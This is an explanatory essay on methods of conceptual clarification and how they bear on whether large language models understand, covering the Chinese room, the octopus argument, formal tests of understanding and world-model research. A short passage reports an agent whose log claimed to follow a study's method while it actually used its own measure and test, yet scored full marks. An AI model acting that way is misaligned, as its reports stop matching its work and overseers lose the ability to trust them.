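# Clarifying "Understanding", "Agency" and "Intelligence" in Debates about AI

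## What does it mean to clarify a concept, and what is the alternative?

Conceptual clarification is the attempt to make the meaning of a word or idea more exact, either by describing how people already use it or by proposing a better use. Philosophers have done this at least since Socrates asked what justice and knowledge are. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), the words at issue are "understanding", "agency" and "intelligence". People argue over whether a chatbot understands what it writes, or whether a program that books flights is an agent, and it is often unclear what answering yes would commit them to. Some researchers want definitions before the argument continues. Others expect good definitions to come only as a by-product of a good theory, and some sceptics expect neither good definitions nor a good theory.

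Most of these arguments now concern large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers train it on text. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training procedure changes the numbers slightly so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. To write, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. Developers usually train the network further on sample conversations, people's ratings of its answers and tasks whose results a computer can check. This produces an assistant that follows instructions.

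Developers turn an assistant into an "agent" by wrapping an ordinary program around the model. The program supplies a goal and a list of tools, such as web search or a calendar. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the task ends or a limit stops it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) gives the example of a restaurant booking. The system asks the user about cuisine, place and time, checks the calendar for clashes, searches the web, offers the user some options and then submits the restaurant's booking form.

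### One word, several treatments

Gabriel and colleagues also contrast the everyday notion of chance with the mathematician's probability measure. One method of clarification, *conceptual analysis*, starts from the everyday notion. The analyst looks at how people use the word and tries to state necessary and sufficient conditions for it to apply, assuming that there is a right answer and that usage is evidence for it. But people use "chance" in several senses. "We met by chance" means that nobody planned the meeting, "she never had a chance" is about opportunity, and "there is a good chance of rain" is about likelihood. An analysis that fits this usage would probably end with several definitions, as a dictionary entry does.

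*Conceptual engineering* means assessing a concept and changing it so that it serves its purpose better. For a statistician's calculations, for example, a probability measure is much better than the everyday notion of chance, because it leaves out luck, planning and opportunity. A probability measure is a function P that gives each event in a specified collection a number between 0 and 1, with 1 for the event that covers every possible outcome. If no two of the events A₁, A₂, … can happen together, then P(A₁ or A₂ or …) = P(A₁) + P(A₂) + ….

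Gabriel and colleagues engineered their own definition of "AI assistant" in the same spirit, partly because the phrase was too new and too loosely used to have a stable meaning to analyse. That reason does not apply to "understanding", which people have used to describe one another for centuries, so re-engineering it risks losing more of an established meaning.

The field covers much more than definitions. Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett (2020), in *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics*, include assessing concepts, proposing improvements and campaigning to get those proposals adopted. Someone who finds a concept defective can live with it, abandon it, improve it, or replace it for certain purposes. A weather service that publishes "30 per cent" where it used to publish "some chance of rain" has replaced a concept for the purpose of forecasting.

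*Explication* is the oldest worked-out version of the idea. Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher of the Vienna Circle, used the term from 1945 for replacing a vague concept with an exact one that serves a stated purpose. The work begins informally, with examples that show which use of the word is meant. Carnap found two uses of "probability": the degree to which evidence supports a statement, and how often something happens in the long run. The second use can fit "the chance of heads is one half" but hardly fits "the chance that this theory is right".

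Carnap then judged the replacement by four criteria, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on him sets out, and each is a matter of degree:

- **Similarity.** The new concept should still serve the uses that the preparatory work picked out. It need not cover exactly the same cases. Carnap's example is the whale, which common sense counted as a fish and biologists reclassified because it suited their research.
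- **Exactness.** Explicit rules should govern its use, where possible inside a clear system of other concepts.
- **Fruitfulness.** It should turn up in many laws or theorems and connect with theories that already work.
- **Simplicity.** This counts last, between candidates that do equally well on the rest.

On this view, no explication is simply correct, because the concept it replaces is too inexact to match exactly. An explication can only be better or worse than another for a particular purpose.

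Carnap's treatment of "confirmation" is a good example of what the method can achieve. Carnap saw that when scientists say evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, they might mean either of two things. E confirms H *absolutely* if P(H | E), the probability of H given E, is above some threshold. E confirms H *incrementally* if P(H | E) > P(H), meaning that the evidence raises the probability of H. Suppose that one person in a hundred has a disease, and that a test detects 90 per cent of cases and gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of healthy people. A positive result raises the probability of disease from 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. This is strong incremental confirmation, but with a threshold of one half it is not absolute confirmation.

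Carl Hempel showed in 1945 that a few principles about confirmation, each plausible on its own, together imply that every statement confirms every other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of the principles hold for absolute confirmation and others for incremental confirmation, and the absurdity comes from mixing them. Carnap himself had conflated the two in parts of his first edition. Separating them was a real success for clarification, though it relied on probability theory, which mathematicians had already built.

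An exact definition can also leave open how to apply a concept. In *Explication Defended*, Maher (2007) points out that the laws of probability give truths of logic the value 1 but fix hardly any other probabilities, so a person can know precisely what a probability measure is and have no idea what the probability of rain is. Maher argues that the laws alone are not an explication by Carnap's standard, because the rules for using a concept should determine when a sentence containing it is true.

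An *operational definition* defines a term by the procedure used to measure it. For example, the chance of heads might be defined as the share of heads in 10,000 tosses. Anyone can apply this definition, but another 10,000 tosses will give a slightly different "chance", and the chance is undefined for a coin that is never tossed.

The larger worry is that the procedure may not capture what people wanted to know. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, discuss this worry for "fairness" in automated lending. An auditor can compare how often different groups get loans, or how often particular kinds of error occur in each group, but in nearly all cases no system can satisfy every such measure at once. In simulations they cite, equalising approval rates sometimes harmed the disadvantaged group, because many of its members received loans they could not repay. They propose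 deciding which conception of fairness suits the setting before choosing a metric, so every measurement would require some conceptual engineering first.

*Deconfusion* comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute coined the name for work that makes it possible to think about a topic without falling into nonsense. The confusion may involve more than a single word, and the work may produce something other than a definition. A researcher studying "chance" might start by asking how likely it is that the trillionth decimal digit of pi is a 7. One in ten seems a sensible answer for anyone who has not computed the digit. But arithmetic fixes the digit, and a standard probability measure assigns probability 1 to a provable statement and 0 to its denial. A reasoner with limited time therefore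 can't rely on the exact concept, and the researcher tries to find out what such a reasoner should use instead. Researchers at the institute took up this puzzle.

### Disputes about words

Clarifying concepts matters because unclear words do damage. The damage people most often allege is the *verbal dispute*, a disagreement that exists only because the parties use a word differently. William James gave the standard example in *Pragmatism* (1907). A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk stays between them and they always face each other. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "go round" means to be north of the animal, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means to be in front of it, then at its side, then behind it. The people arguing agree about where the man and the squirrel were at every moment, so they disagree only about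 what "go round" means.

David Chalmers proposes in *Verbal Disputes* (2011) that the parties in such cases disagree about the meaning of an expression in the disputed sentence, and that their dispute over the sentence arises entirely from that disagreement. Whether a dispute is verbal therefore doesn't depend on the sentence alone. Two people who agree on all the movements, but not on whether the animal was a squirrel or a mouse, can have a substantive dispute over the same sentence. The parties to a verbal dispute also needn't mean different things. Both may intend "go round" in its standard English sense, so that one of them is simply mistaken about English, and the argument is as pointless as before. Many disputes are only partly verbal, and two people can also agree on a sentence only because they interpret it differently.

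Asking people for definitions is an unreliable way to catch this, since most people cannot define most of the words they use. Chalmers offers a test that needs no definitions, which he calls the method of elimination. Let S be the disputed sentence and T the suspect word in it.

1. Ban T, and with it any words that both sides accept as synonyms or close relatives.
2. Look for a new sentence, S′, in the vocabulary that is left. The parties must disagree about S′, not just verbally, and that disagreement must be part of the old one. Roughly, if they came to agree that S′ is true, reasonable parties would agree that S is true, and likewise if they agreed that S′ is false.
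3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute had some substance, and the parties can carry on with S′. If there is none, the dispute was about the word, barring an exception that concerns very basic words.

If people arguing about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer couldn't use the word "murderer", they would still disagree about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife, so their dispute isn't only about the word. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, is massive enough to be nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit, which excluded Pluto. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* entry treats this as a model explication. But if the two sides of the debate over whether Pluto is a planet couldn't use the word "planet", it is hard to find anything about Pluto itself that they would still disagree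 about.

They may well have disagreed about whether astronomers should respect tradition. Chalmers does not count that as an S′, because it bears on Pluto only through the question of what "planet" ought to mean. He grants that questions about what a word ought to mean are substantive and sometimes important. For example, a court's decision on whether an act counts as "torture" affects people's lives even when everyone knows what happened.

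A quick way to test whether a dispute over a question of the form "What is X?" is merely verbal is to replace X with a separate term for each party's definition. Suppose one party holds that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and the other that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. They can stop using the word "freedom" and call the first ability freedom₁ and the second freedom₂. If they now disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂, that is their real disagreement. If they agree about everything that freedom₁ and freedom₂ can and cannot do, they were disagreeing only about the word "freedom".

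Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays shaped much of the early AI-safety community, gave similar advice in 2008. He called it "tabooing" a word, after the party game in which players must describe something without using the obvious words. His example is the dispute over whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. If the disputants can't use the word "sound", one has to say that the tree makes vibrations in the air and the other that nobody has an experience of hearing, and neither wants to deny the other's claim. Tabooing is looser than Chalmers's procedure, and Yudkowsky doesn't explain when it fails. People can also use it alone to check whether they have a thought behind a word, and Chalmers recommends elimination for that purpose too.

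The test fails when the language has no other words for stating the disagreement. If "tall" were a language's only predicate and it were banned, speakers could not state a disagreement about height even if they had one. Chalmers thinks the same thing happens in English with a few very basic concepts. Two people may agree on every physical and behavioural fact about mice and still disagree on whether mice are conscious. If "conscious" is banned, they will turn to phrases like "have experiences" or "there is something it is like to be a mouse", which express the same idea. The same is true of "ought". Chalmers calls these bedrock disputes. When the parties find no S′, their dispute is either bedrock or verbal, and the test cannot distinguish the two.

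We have to judge that on other grounds, and philosophers disagree about it. Chalmers regards consciousness as bedrock. Daniel Dennett held that once we know how a creature functions (what it can discriminate, report and so on), any further question about its consciousness is empty. Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the natural response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over, so people who mistake a substantive dispute for a verbal one are likely to abandon a question that is still open.

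### Turing's substitution and Strawson's complaint

Chalmers concludes from all this that, in general, we should stop asking what X is and instead ask what we wanted X to do, then see what can do it. Alan Turing made a similar move in 1950 in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He opened with the question "Can machines think?" and allowed that one ought to begin by defining the terms, but declined to do so. If the meaning of "think" lies in ordinary usage, he reasoned, the way to answer the question would be an opinion poll, which is absurd. He replaced the question with one he called closely related, based on an imitation game. In this game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

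Turing said that he was replacing the question "Can machines think?", not defining thinking, and that seems right, though commentators often describe his game as an operational definition. He thought the original question too meaningless to deserve discussion. He also conceded that a machine might think in its own way and still play the game badly, which would be impossible if the game defined thinking. The new question is much more exact, and an experiment can answer it. But the result bears on the original question only for someone who already accepts that anything able to converse that well thinks, and the game cannot show that.

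Peter Strawson, an Oxford philosopher who worked on ordinary language, raised this complaint against explication in general in 1963. He held that philosophical problems arise from concepts people use outside science. Laying down rules for an exact scientific concept therefore does not solve them; it is, in his words, "to change the subject". He compared it to handing a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart.

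Carnap answered by comparing ordinary language to a pocketknife, which is useful for many purposes but too crude for some. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome, an instrument made for cutting them. In the same way, people can replace an ordinary concept with a more precise one when the ordinary one doesn't suit their purpose, and doing so doesn't evade the problem. He also believed that many philosophical puzzles arise because ordinary language is imprecise, and that they disappear when more precise language replaces it.

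Maher sides with Carnap but finds this reply inadequate. Strawson's questioner has a problem about the pocketknife itself, and the bacteriologist does not, which is why nobody blames the bacteriologist. Maher offers a more modest defence. He grants that an exact counterpart to a question does not answer the question, but says that trying to write one often shows that the original was ambiguous or incomplete. If the new concept has matched the old one well in other cases, the result it gives is some evidence about the present case. One can also translate the formal proof back into ordinary words and see whether it is still convincing.

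Maher tries to formalise Jean Nicod's claim that a law such as "all ravens are black" becomes more probable when someone observes a black raven. The attempt shows that Nicod left out the observer's background knowledge, which affects how an observation changes the law's probability. If the observer has no background knowledge, the formal version of the claim is false. Maher argues that the reasoning behind this result still holds when put into plain words, which gives a reason to think that Nicod's original claim is also false.

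By Maher's standard, the imitation game helps only up to a point. It made people say whether they cared about behaviour or about something behind it. The argument that conversation matches thought well in other cases is much weaker, because those cases are human beings, and people dispute whether conversation is also a decent guide to thought in machines.

### Theory-building, ontology and natural kinds

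*Theory-building* develops a set of linked concepts that explain and predict, and its definitions come out of the theory. The methods described so far start instead with a word that somebody found troublesome. Assayers could recognise gold by its weight and its resistance to acids long before anyone knew what gold was. Atomic theory later gave chemists their definition of gold as the element with 79 protons in its nucleus, which they could not have reached by studying the word "gold". The theory also explained why the old tests agreed with one another.

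In this debate, an *ontology* is the set of basic concepts a field uses to describe its subject (philosophers also use the word for the study of what exists). Eighteenth-century chemists described burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. Defining phlogiston more carefully would have been of little use, because the better account of burning involves oxygen and no phlogiston. Someone who suspects that "intelligence" or "agency" will likewise have no place in a better account will look for other concepts instead of a sharper definition, though the search may take a long time and may fail.

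The contrast with explication is less stark than it sounds. Brun (2016) describes explication as re-engineering concepts for the sake of theory. Carnap requires the new concept to be fruitful, and a concept proves fruitful by appearing in laws that somebody has found. For example, biologists stopped classifying whales as fish because they had a great deal to say about mammals. The disagreement is over which work should come first, and how much an exact concept is worth while there are few laws for it to appear in.

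How much a theory could tell us depends on whether the words refer to *natural kinds*, categories that reflect how the world is divided and not just the interests of the people classifying it. Gold is the usual example of a natural kind, whereas a weed is any plant the gardener does not want. If intelligence is like gold, researchers can discover what it is, and defining it too early may mislead them. If it is more like "weed", research will not uncover its true meaning, and people have to choose a definition that suits their purposes. Chalmers expects a typical philosophical term to have several related concepts, each useful for a different purpose, and expects it to matter little which of them keeps the name. He extends this view even to "gene", a word that came from a successful science.

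## Is the dispute over whether language models understand a dispute about words?

In 2022 researchers asked specialists in natural language processing, the field that builds language software, whether they agreed that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, could understand natural language "in some non-trivial sense". Of the 480 who answered, 51 per cent agreed and 49 per cent disagreed (Mitchell and Krakauer, *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, 2022).

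The survey predates ChatGPT, so it records what specialists thought before most people had used a chatbot. It is hard to tell what the two halves disagreed about. Someone who counts passing difficult exams as a non-trivial kind of understanding would say yes, while someone who thinks understanding requires feeling something would say no, even if both expected the model to pass the same exams.

A newer survey, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), collected answers from 303 researchers in NLP, machine learning, linguistics, cognitive science and neuroscience. Only 29 per cent regarded current systems as "intelligent". This does not settle whether opinion has moved, because the researchers were judging intelligence rather than understanding, and existing systems rather than what a text-only model could do in principle.

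Outsiders can also easily misread NLP researchers' vocabulary. *NLP Meets the World* (2025) points out that these researchers have used cognitive terms differently from the general public since before LLMs existed. For example, GLUE, a standard set of tests from 2018, stands for General Language Understanding Evaluation. A researcher who reports progress in "language understanding" may mean only that a score on such tests went up.

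### Four things people may mean

The least demanding sense of "understanding" is reliable *performance*, meaning that the system does a task well, including versions that are new to it. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test that shows why the new versions matter. A model reads an argument, such as one for letting felons vote, and chooses which of two statements fits it. BERT, an early language model, came close to human scores. Researchers then found that the presence of words like "not" helped predict the right answer. When they changed the questions to remove that clue, BERT did no better than guessing.

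Other people mean that the system has a *world model*, an internal representation of things and their connections that it uses to work out its answers. Mitchell and Krakauer argue that human understanding consists largely of such models, which are compact and describe causes. They give Newton's account of the planets as an example of how compact such a model can be.

A third sense is *reference*, the relation between a word and what it is about. When a hiker shouts "bear", the word is about bears. Philosophers call this aboutness "intentionality". In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024) narrows the question of understanding to the meaning of words and sentences, arguing that progress there would also help with the broader question.

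Finally, some people use "understanding" to mean *conscious experience*. An LLM can use the word "tickle" correctly, but on this view it doesn't understand the word, because it has never felt a tickle.

Something can have some of these without the others. A chess engine beats every human player, but few people think it experiences anything. A beginner has experiences and can refer to bishops, but plays badly.

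### The Chinese room

John Searle's thought experiment of 1980 is the most famous argument that computers do not understand. Someone who can't read Chinese sits alone in a room with a rule book, which gives instructions for turning one string of Chinese characters into another by their shapes alone. People outside pass in questions, the person follows the rules, and fluent Chinese answers come out. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

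1. By following the rule book, the person does everything that a computer does when it runs a program.
2. The answers are as good as those of a native speaker.
3. The person does not understand Chinese.
4. If following the program does not make the person understand Chinese, running the program does not make anything else understand it either.
5. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

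Step 2 grants that the room performs excellently, so the conclusion is false if "understanding" means performance. The argument doesn't bear on world models either, because Searle doesn't specify what is in the rule book. A book that listed an answer for every question would contain no model of anything, while one that told the person to keep notes on who is where in a story would contain at least a small one. The remaining senses of "understanding" are reference and experience. Searle wrote in 2010 that he had shown a program to be insufficient for "consciousness or intentionality" (quoted in Goldstein and Stanovsky, *Do Zombies Understand?*, 2024).

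Critics of step 1 accept it in principle but say it misleads the imagination. An LLM with 100 billion adjustable numbers needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions per token. A person doing one operation per second would need more than 6,000 years to produce each token, and our intuitions about a man with a book probably don't tell us much about a process of that size. Step 2 is a stipulation, and few people dispute step 3.

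Most of the argument has been over step 4. According to the *systems reply*, the person is only one part of the system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rule book and work outdoors, leaving no larger system, and would still not understand any Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that the memorised program might then understand Chinese without the person being aware of it. This sounds strange, but Searle needs an argument that it is impossible, and he mainly has the intuition that it is. The systems reply shows that step 4 needs more support than the story provides, though not that the room understands.

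### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two computational linguists, aimed their argument of 2020 directly at language models. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and eventually cuts in and impersonates one of the islanders. Small talk goes well. Then the other islander meets a bear and asks for help in fending it off, and the octopus, which knows nothing about bears, can't give any. The reasoning behind the story has three premises:

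1. Meaning is a relation between language and something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only language.
3. Nobody can learn a relation between two things by observing only one of them.

It follows that a language model cannot learn meaning, however large it is. The premises need the referential sense. But the story ends with the octopus failing at a task, so it also implies a prediction about performance, which the Chinese room does not. That prediction has done badly for LLMs, because present-day chatbots give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller's defenders can fairly reply that developers trained the chatbots on a great deal of text about bears, while the octopus had only two people's chatter. But in that case the octopus is a poor guide to what a system can learn from most of the written record.

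*Agentic Large Language Models*, an October 2026 textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, collects the main replies. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject the first premise because they think a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, which a model can learn from text. Few people have ever perceived a quark or a prime number, yet many have both concepts. This argument is convincing for "prime number" but much less so for "tickle".

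The second premise is no longer true of many systems in use. Developers also train models on images and sound, and agents get feedback from their actions, such as being unable to open a file they have deleted. Van Duijn and colleagues think this weakens the octopus argument, but they have two reservations. The feedback mostly reaches the model as more text, and it changes the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) only if developers later train on it. They also know of no test of whether acting changes how a model represents the words involved.

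Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen dispute the third premise, arguing that a speaker can refer to a thing without personal contact with it. People can refer to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano because they belong to a community whose use of the name goes back to him, and a model that learns from the community's writing may inherit the reference in the same way. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that models trained only on text represent colour terms in a pattern that matches human colour perception. The models had therefore learned something about how colours are related, but a matching pattern is not enough for reference.

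### What is left when the word is banned

Suppose Ann says a chatbot understands contract law because it answers exam questions well, and Ben says it doesn't because it has no experiences. Under the elimination test, they must restate their views without using "understand", "comprehend" or "grasp". Ann now says that the chatbot answers exam questions well, and Ben says that it has no experiences. If each accepts the other's claim, their dispute was verbal. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) takes this view of the whole debate, holding that whether LLMs understand "all depends on the criteria defining understanding".

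But other people disagree with Ann about more than the criteria. Someone may predict that the chatbot will fail when the questions take an unfamiliar form, or suspect that its knowledge of law consists of disconnected fragments. Experiments can provide evidence about both claims. Someone else may deny that the chatbot's sentences are about contracts. That disagreement also remains when the word "understand" is banned, but settling it requires a theory of reference as well as facts about the chatbot. And if Ben meets someone who thinks that the chatbot does have experiences, their dispute is of the kind that Chalmers calls bedrock and Dennett would call empty.

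Goldstein and Stanovsky offer a thought experiment that divides people on the last of these issues. Z, named after the philosophers' zombie (a being physically identical to a human but without experiences), is an open-source chatbot that does better than people on every language test anyone will ever devise, seemingly without any subjective experience. Does Z understand? People who say yes hold what Goldstein and Stanovsky call the *functional* definition, under which a model understands a task if it performs at least as well as a human expert. People who say no hold the *conscious* definition, which also requires subjective experience.

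The functional definition implies that chess engines understand chess, and Goldstein and Stanovsky accept this. They think it explains why researchers moved on from chess to Go once computers had mastered chess, and from older language tests to newer ones.

Searle's own example reveals a flaw in the conscious definition. The person who has memorised the rule book performs as well as a Chinese speaker and is also conscious, so by this definition the person understands Chinese, which Searle denied. The definition requires the system to be conscious, but does not require that its experience be connected with the task. People who give Searle's answer want the person to be conscious of what the Chinese sentences mean.

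Goldstein and Stanovsky also go too far in suggesting that consciousness underlies the whole debate. They cite a passage in which Bender and co-authors say that people who talk to each other share common ground, have intentions and model one another's mental states. Someone can require all of these for understanding without taking a view about conscious experience.

They consider the objection that whether Z understands depends on how Z works, since a system that looked up memorised answers would not understand. They reply that Z cannot be such a system, because finite hardware can't store an answer to each of the infinitely many texts that language allows, so a system of that kind would fail some test. This reply works for Z because Z, by stipulation, passes every possible test. Real systems have passed only a finite number of tests, so it matters a great deal how they produced their answers.

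Another objector finds Z inconceivable, believing that such performance requires something consciousness does. This objector expects that no unconscious machine will ever perform like Z, so their disagreement with someone who holds the functional definition is about more than a word. That prediction would be hard to check without an agreed test for consciousness.

### A definition with numbers in it

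Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, give the performance sense a mathematical form. Nobody simply understands, they observe; people understand arithmetic, or magnetism. So the definition starts from a *domain*, which consists of a set of questions Q, a probability distribution over them, a set of answers that includes "I don't know", and a scoring function S that gives each answer to a question a score from 0 to 1. They call an answer with a score of 0 ridiculous. A system that gives the answer ans(q) to question q understands the domain if it meets two conditions when q is drawn at random:

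- its average score is high enough: E[S(q, ans(q))] ≥ PG, where PG is a passing grade such as 0.7;
- it is almost never ridiculous: P(S(q, ans(q)) = 0) ≤ RID, where RID is a very small number.

The second condition reflects a common complaint about LLMs, that they would give a brilliant answer and then an absurd one.

An examiner cannot ask every question in a large domain but can gain confidence from a random sample. Suppose the examiner sets a passing grade of 0.7 and wants a 95 per cent chance that the system will give no ridiculous answers to 100 questions. If each answer has probability r of being ridiculous, that chance is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰, so r must be at most 1 − 0.95^(1/100), or about 0.0005.

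The examiner asks ten questions, and the average score is 0.9. The examiner can then be 95 per cent confident only that the true average is above 0.55. After 100 questions with the same average, the bound rises to 0.81, and the system passes the first condition. The second condition takes far longer to test. A system with a ridiculous-answer rate of r would give n good answers in a row with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. To rule out rates above 0.0005 with 95 per cent confidence, the examiner needs this probability to be at most 0.05 when r is 0.0005, which takes about 5,840 questions without a ridiculous answer. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest 10,000 as a rule of thumb. Paying a person $10 to grade each of those answers would cost $100,000, and the examiner has to repeat the test whenever the model changes.

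They propose using a system's explanations as a shortcut. If the system states a correct procedure for multiplication, the examiner can credit it with correct answers to all multiplication questions and sample only from the other questions. This assumes that the system used the procedure it stated and would use it every time.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded in 2024 that LLMs did not understand any non-trivial domain. That conclusion is now dated, but anyone can run their test again, which is an advantage over most of the debate. People who adopt their definition will still argue about whether a model understands economics, because they will disagree about which questions belong to economics and which answers are ridiculous, but they can write down what they are arguing about. The definition doesn't help people who care about the other senses of "understanding", and the person in the Chinese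 room would satisfy it. Leyton-Brown and Shoham accept that sort of result because they hold that a concept has no meaning beyond its practical effects.

### Can models use the concepts they define?

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on the assumption behind the short cut. It first explains why exams work for people. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku question wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake.

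They formalise this by treating an interpretation of a concept as a function f that assigns 1 to valid examples and statements about the concept and 0 to invalid ones. The correct interpretation is f*. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions such that any human whose answers agree with f* on all of them must interpret the concept as f* does. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it agrees with f* on the whole keystone but differs from it elsewhere. The name comes from the legendary Potemkin villages, which were only façades.

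Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as the keystone. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed 40 per cent of the time both when producing examples and when editing them. They were wrong about 27 per cent of the time when judging whether something was an example. The paper reports this failure rate as 0.55 because it doubles the figure so that 1 represents guessing.

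In another experiment, they asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and later to judge whether what they had produced was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32 per cent of cases, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did so in under 2 per cent.

These large failures show that a good definition from a model is weak evidence that it can use the concept. It is less certain that people don't fail in the same way. The definition of a potemkin depends on which misunderstandings humans can have, but Mancoridis and colleagues compared the models with people only by presenting examples of errors they judged no competent person would make. Teachers have long complained of pupils who can recite a definition but not apply it. Giving the same test to a group of people would have settled how unusual the models were.

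The models also date from 2024 and early 2025. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, measures how far published tests trail the newest systems, and points out that a result is not false just because it is out of date. Finding out whether it holds for newer systems requires running the test again.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a newer case of the same kind, in which an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an economics problem. The agent found the original study and wrote in its log that the method was well defined and replicable. It then used a different measure and a different statistical test of its own devising. Its conclusion happened to point in the right direction, so it received full marks. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a score can hide the gap between what an agent writes about a method and what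 it does.

When a system fails a test, it can also be unclear what it failed to understand. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reviews experiments on whether models can track what other people believe. Tomer Ullman gave GPT-3.5 a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The model correctly said that a person who read the label would expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model often still gave that answer, although the person could see the popcorn. Later researchers used similar stories and found that many such errors disappeared when they stated that people can see through a transparent bag, so the models often lacked knowledge about bags rather than the ability to represent beliefs.

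### Is there a model of the world inside?

The best-known evidence for world models is Othello-GPT, from 2023. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They gave it only lists of moves, never the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained a *probe*, a second program for reading information from a network's internal activity, and found that it could recover the position of the pieces. When they altered the activity so that the probe read a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in the altered position.

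One worry was that the probe was complex enough to compute the board state itself. Neel Nanda and colleagues removed this worry by showing that a much simpler, linear probe was enough if it classified pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

Keyon Vafa, who also worked on the potemkin study, and colleagues got a very different result in 2024 with models they trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan. These models predicted the next turn almost perfectly. But their performance collapsed when the researchers introduced unusual but valid detours, and the street map the researchers reconstructed from the predictions was full of impossible streets and flyovers.

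Van Duijn and colleagues reconcile the two results by looking at the training data. In Vafa's experiments, an Othello model trained on random games passed tests of coherence, but one trained on human championship games did not. Good players reach far fewer of the possible positions than random play does, just as taxi drivers keep to sensible routes. A network seems to learn the structure of a world to the extent that its training data require it.

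They conclude that "world model" is itself ambiguous. In a weak sense, a system has one if a probe can recover the state of the world from its activity. In a strong sense, the world model must also be coherent, help to cause the system's behaviour and work in new situations. They think LLMs mostly have world models in the weak sense, and in the strong sense only where the data are dense enough. Two people who disagree about whether LLMs have world models may therefore disagree only about what the term means.

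In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Beckmann and Queloz try to connect such findings with a philosophical account of understanding. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three levels. A model has *conceptual* understanding if it has one internal representation for the many ways a thing can appear. It has *state-of-the-world* understanding if it connects such representations into facts and keeps track of changes, and *principled* understanding if it finds a rule that unites many facts.

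Their main example for the first level comes from researchers at Anthropic, who found a "feature", a particular pattern of activity, in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. The feature was most active only when the bridge was present. To test whether this was just a correlation, the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model then answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, which showed that the feature's activity affects what the model writes.

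For the third level, Beckmann and Queloz point to "grokking", in which a network that has long been memorising its training examples suddenly begins to do well on new ones, typically as its internal complexity falls. They also stress that crude shortcuts survive alongside the better mechanisms. It therefore makes more sense to ask which mechanism produces a given answer than whether LLMs in general understand. These findings are good evidence against the view that LLMs contain only word statistics. They won't persuade anyone who thinks understanding requires experience, since Beckmann and Queloz chose an account of understanding that doesn't mention it.

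### An argument that no experiment could matter

Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, claims to show that LLMs cannot understand anything, whatever experiments find. In his model, a language pairs each concept with exactly one word. The meanings of the words and the relations among the concepts determine how likely each word is in each context. An LLM learns those probabilities but not the concepts or which word goes with which concept.

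Two communities in different worlds could have no concepts in common but the same number of concepts, and so of words. Their words could also follow one another with the same probabilities, and since the sounds of words are arbitrary, we may suppose that both communities use the same ones. LLMs trained on each community's text would then be identical. Nothing in the model would show whether a word stood for a concept from the first world or the second, and Nissani infers that the words have no meaning for the model.

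Two communities that talk about different things can produce the same text if their language is tiny. If people only ever say "X is the opposite of Y", a community that talks about hot and cold will produce the same text as one that talks about loud and quiet. But once the first community adds that hot things melt ice, the second needs a counterpart to ice, with all the same relations, and something that loud things do to it. Nissani justifies assuming a perfect match across a whole language with the maxim that "what exists, is possible". But the existence of one world with certain word probabilities shows only that such a world is possible, not that a second world with no shared concepts could have the same probabilities.

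If two such worlds existed, the concepts within each would presumably be related in very similar ways, since those relations help to produce the probabilities in Nissani's model. An LLM might learn that shared structure, and it would then have much of what people mean by a world model. So his argument is at most about reference.

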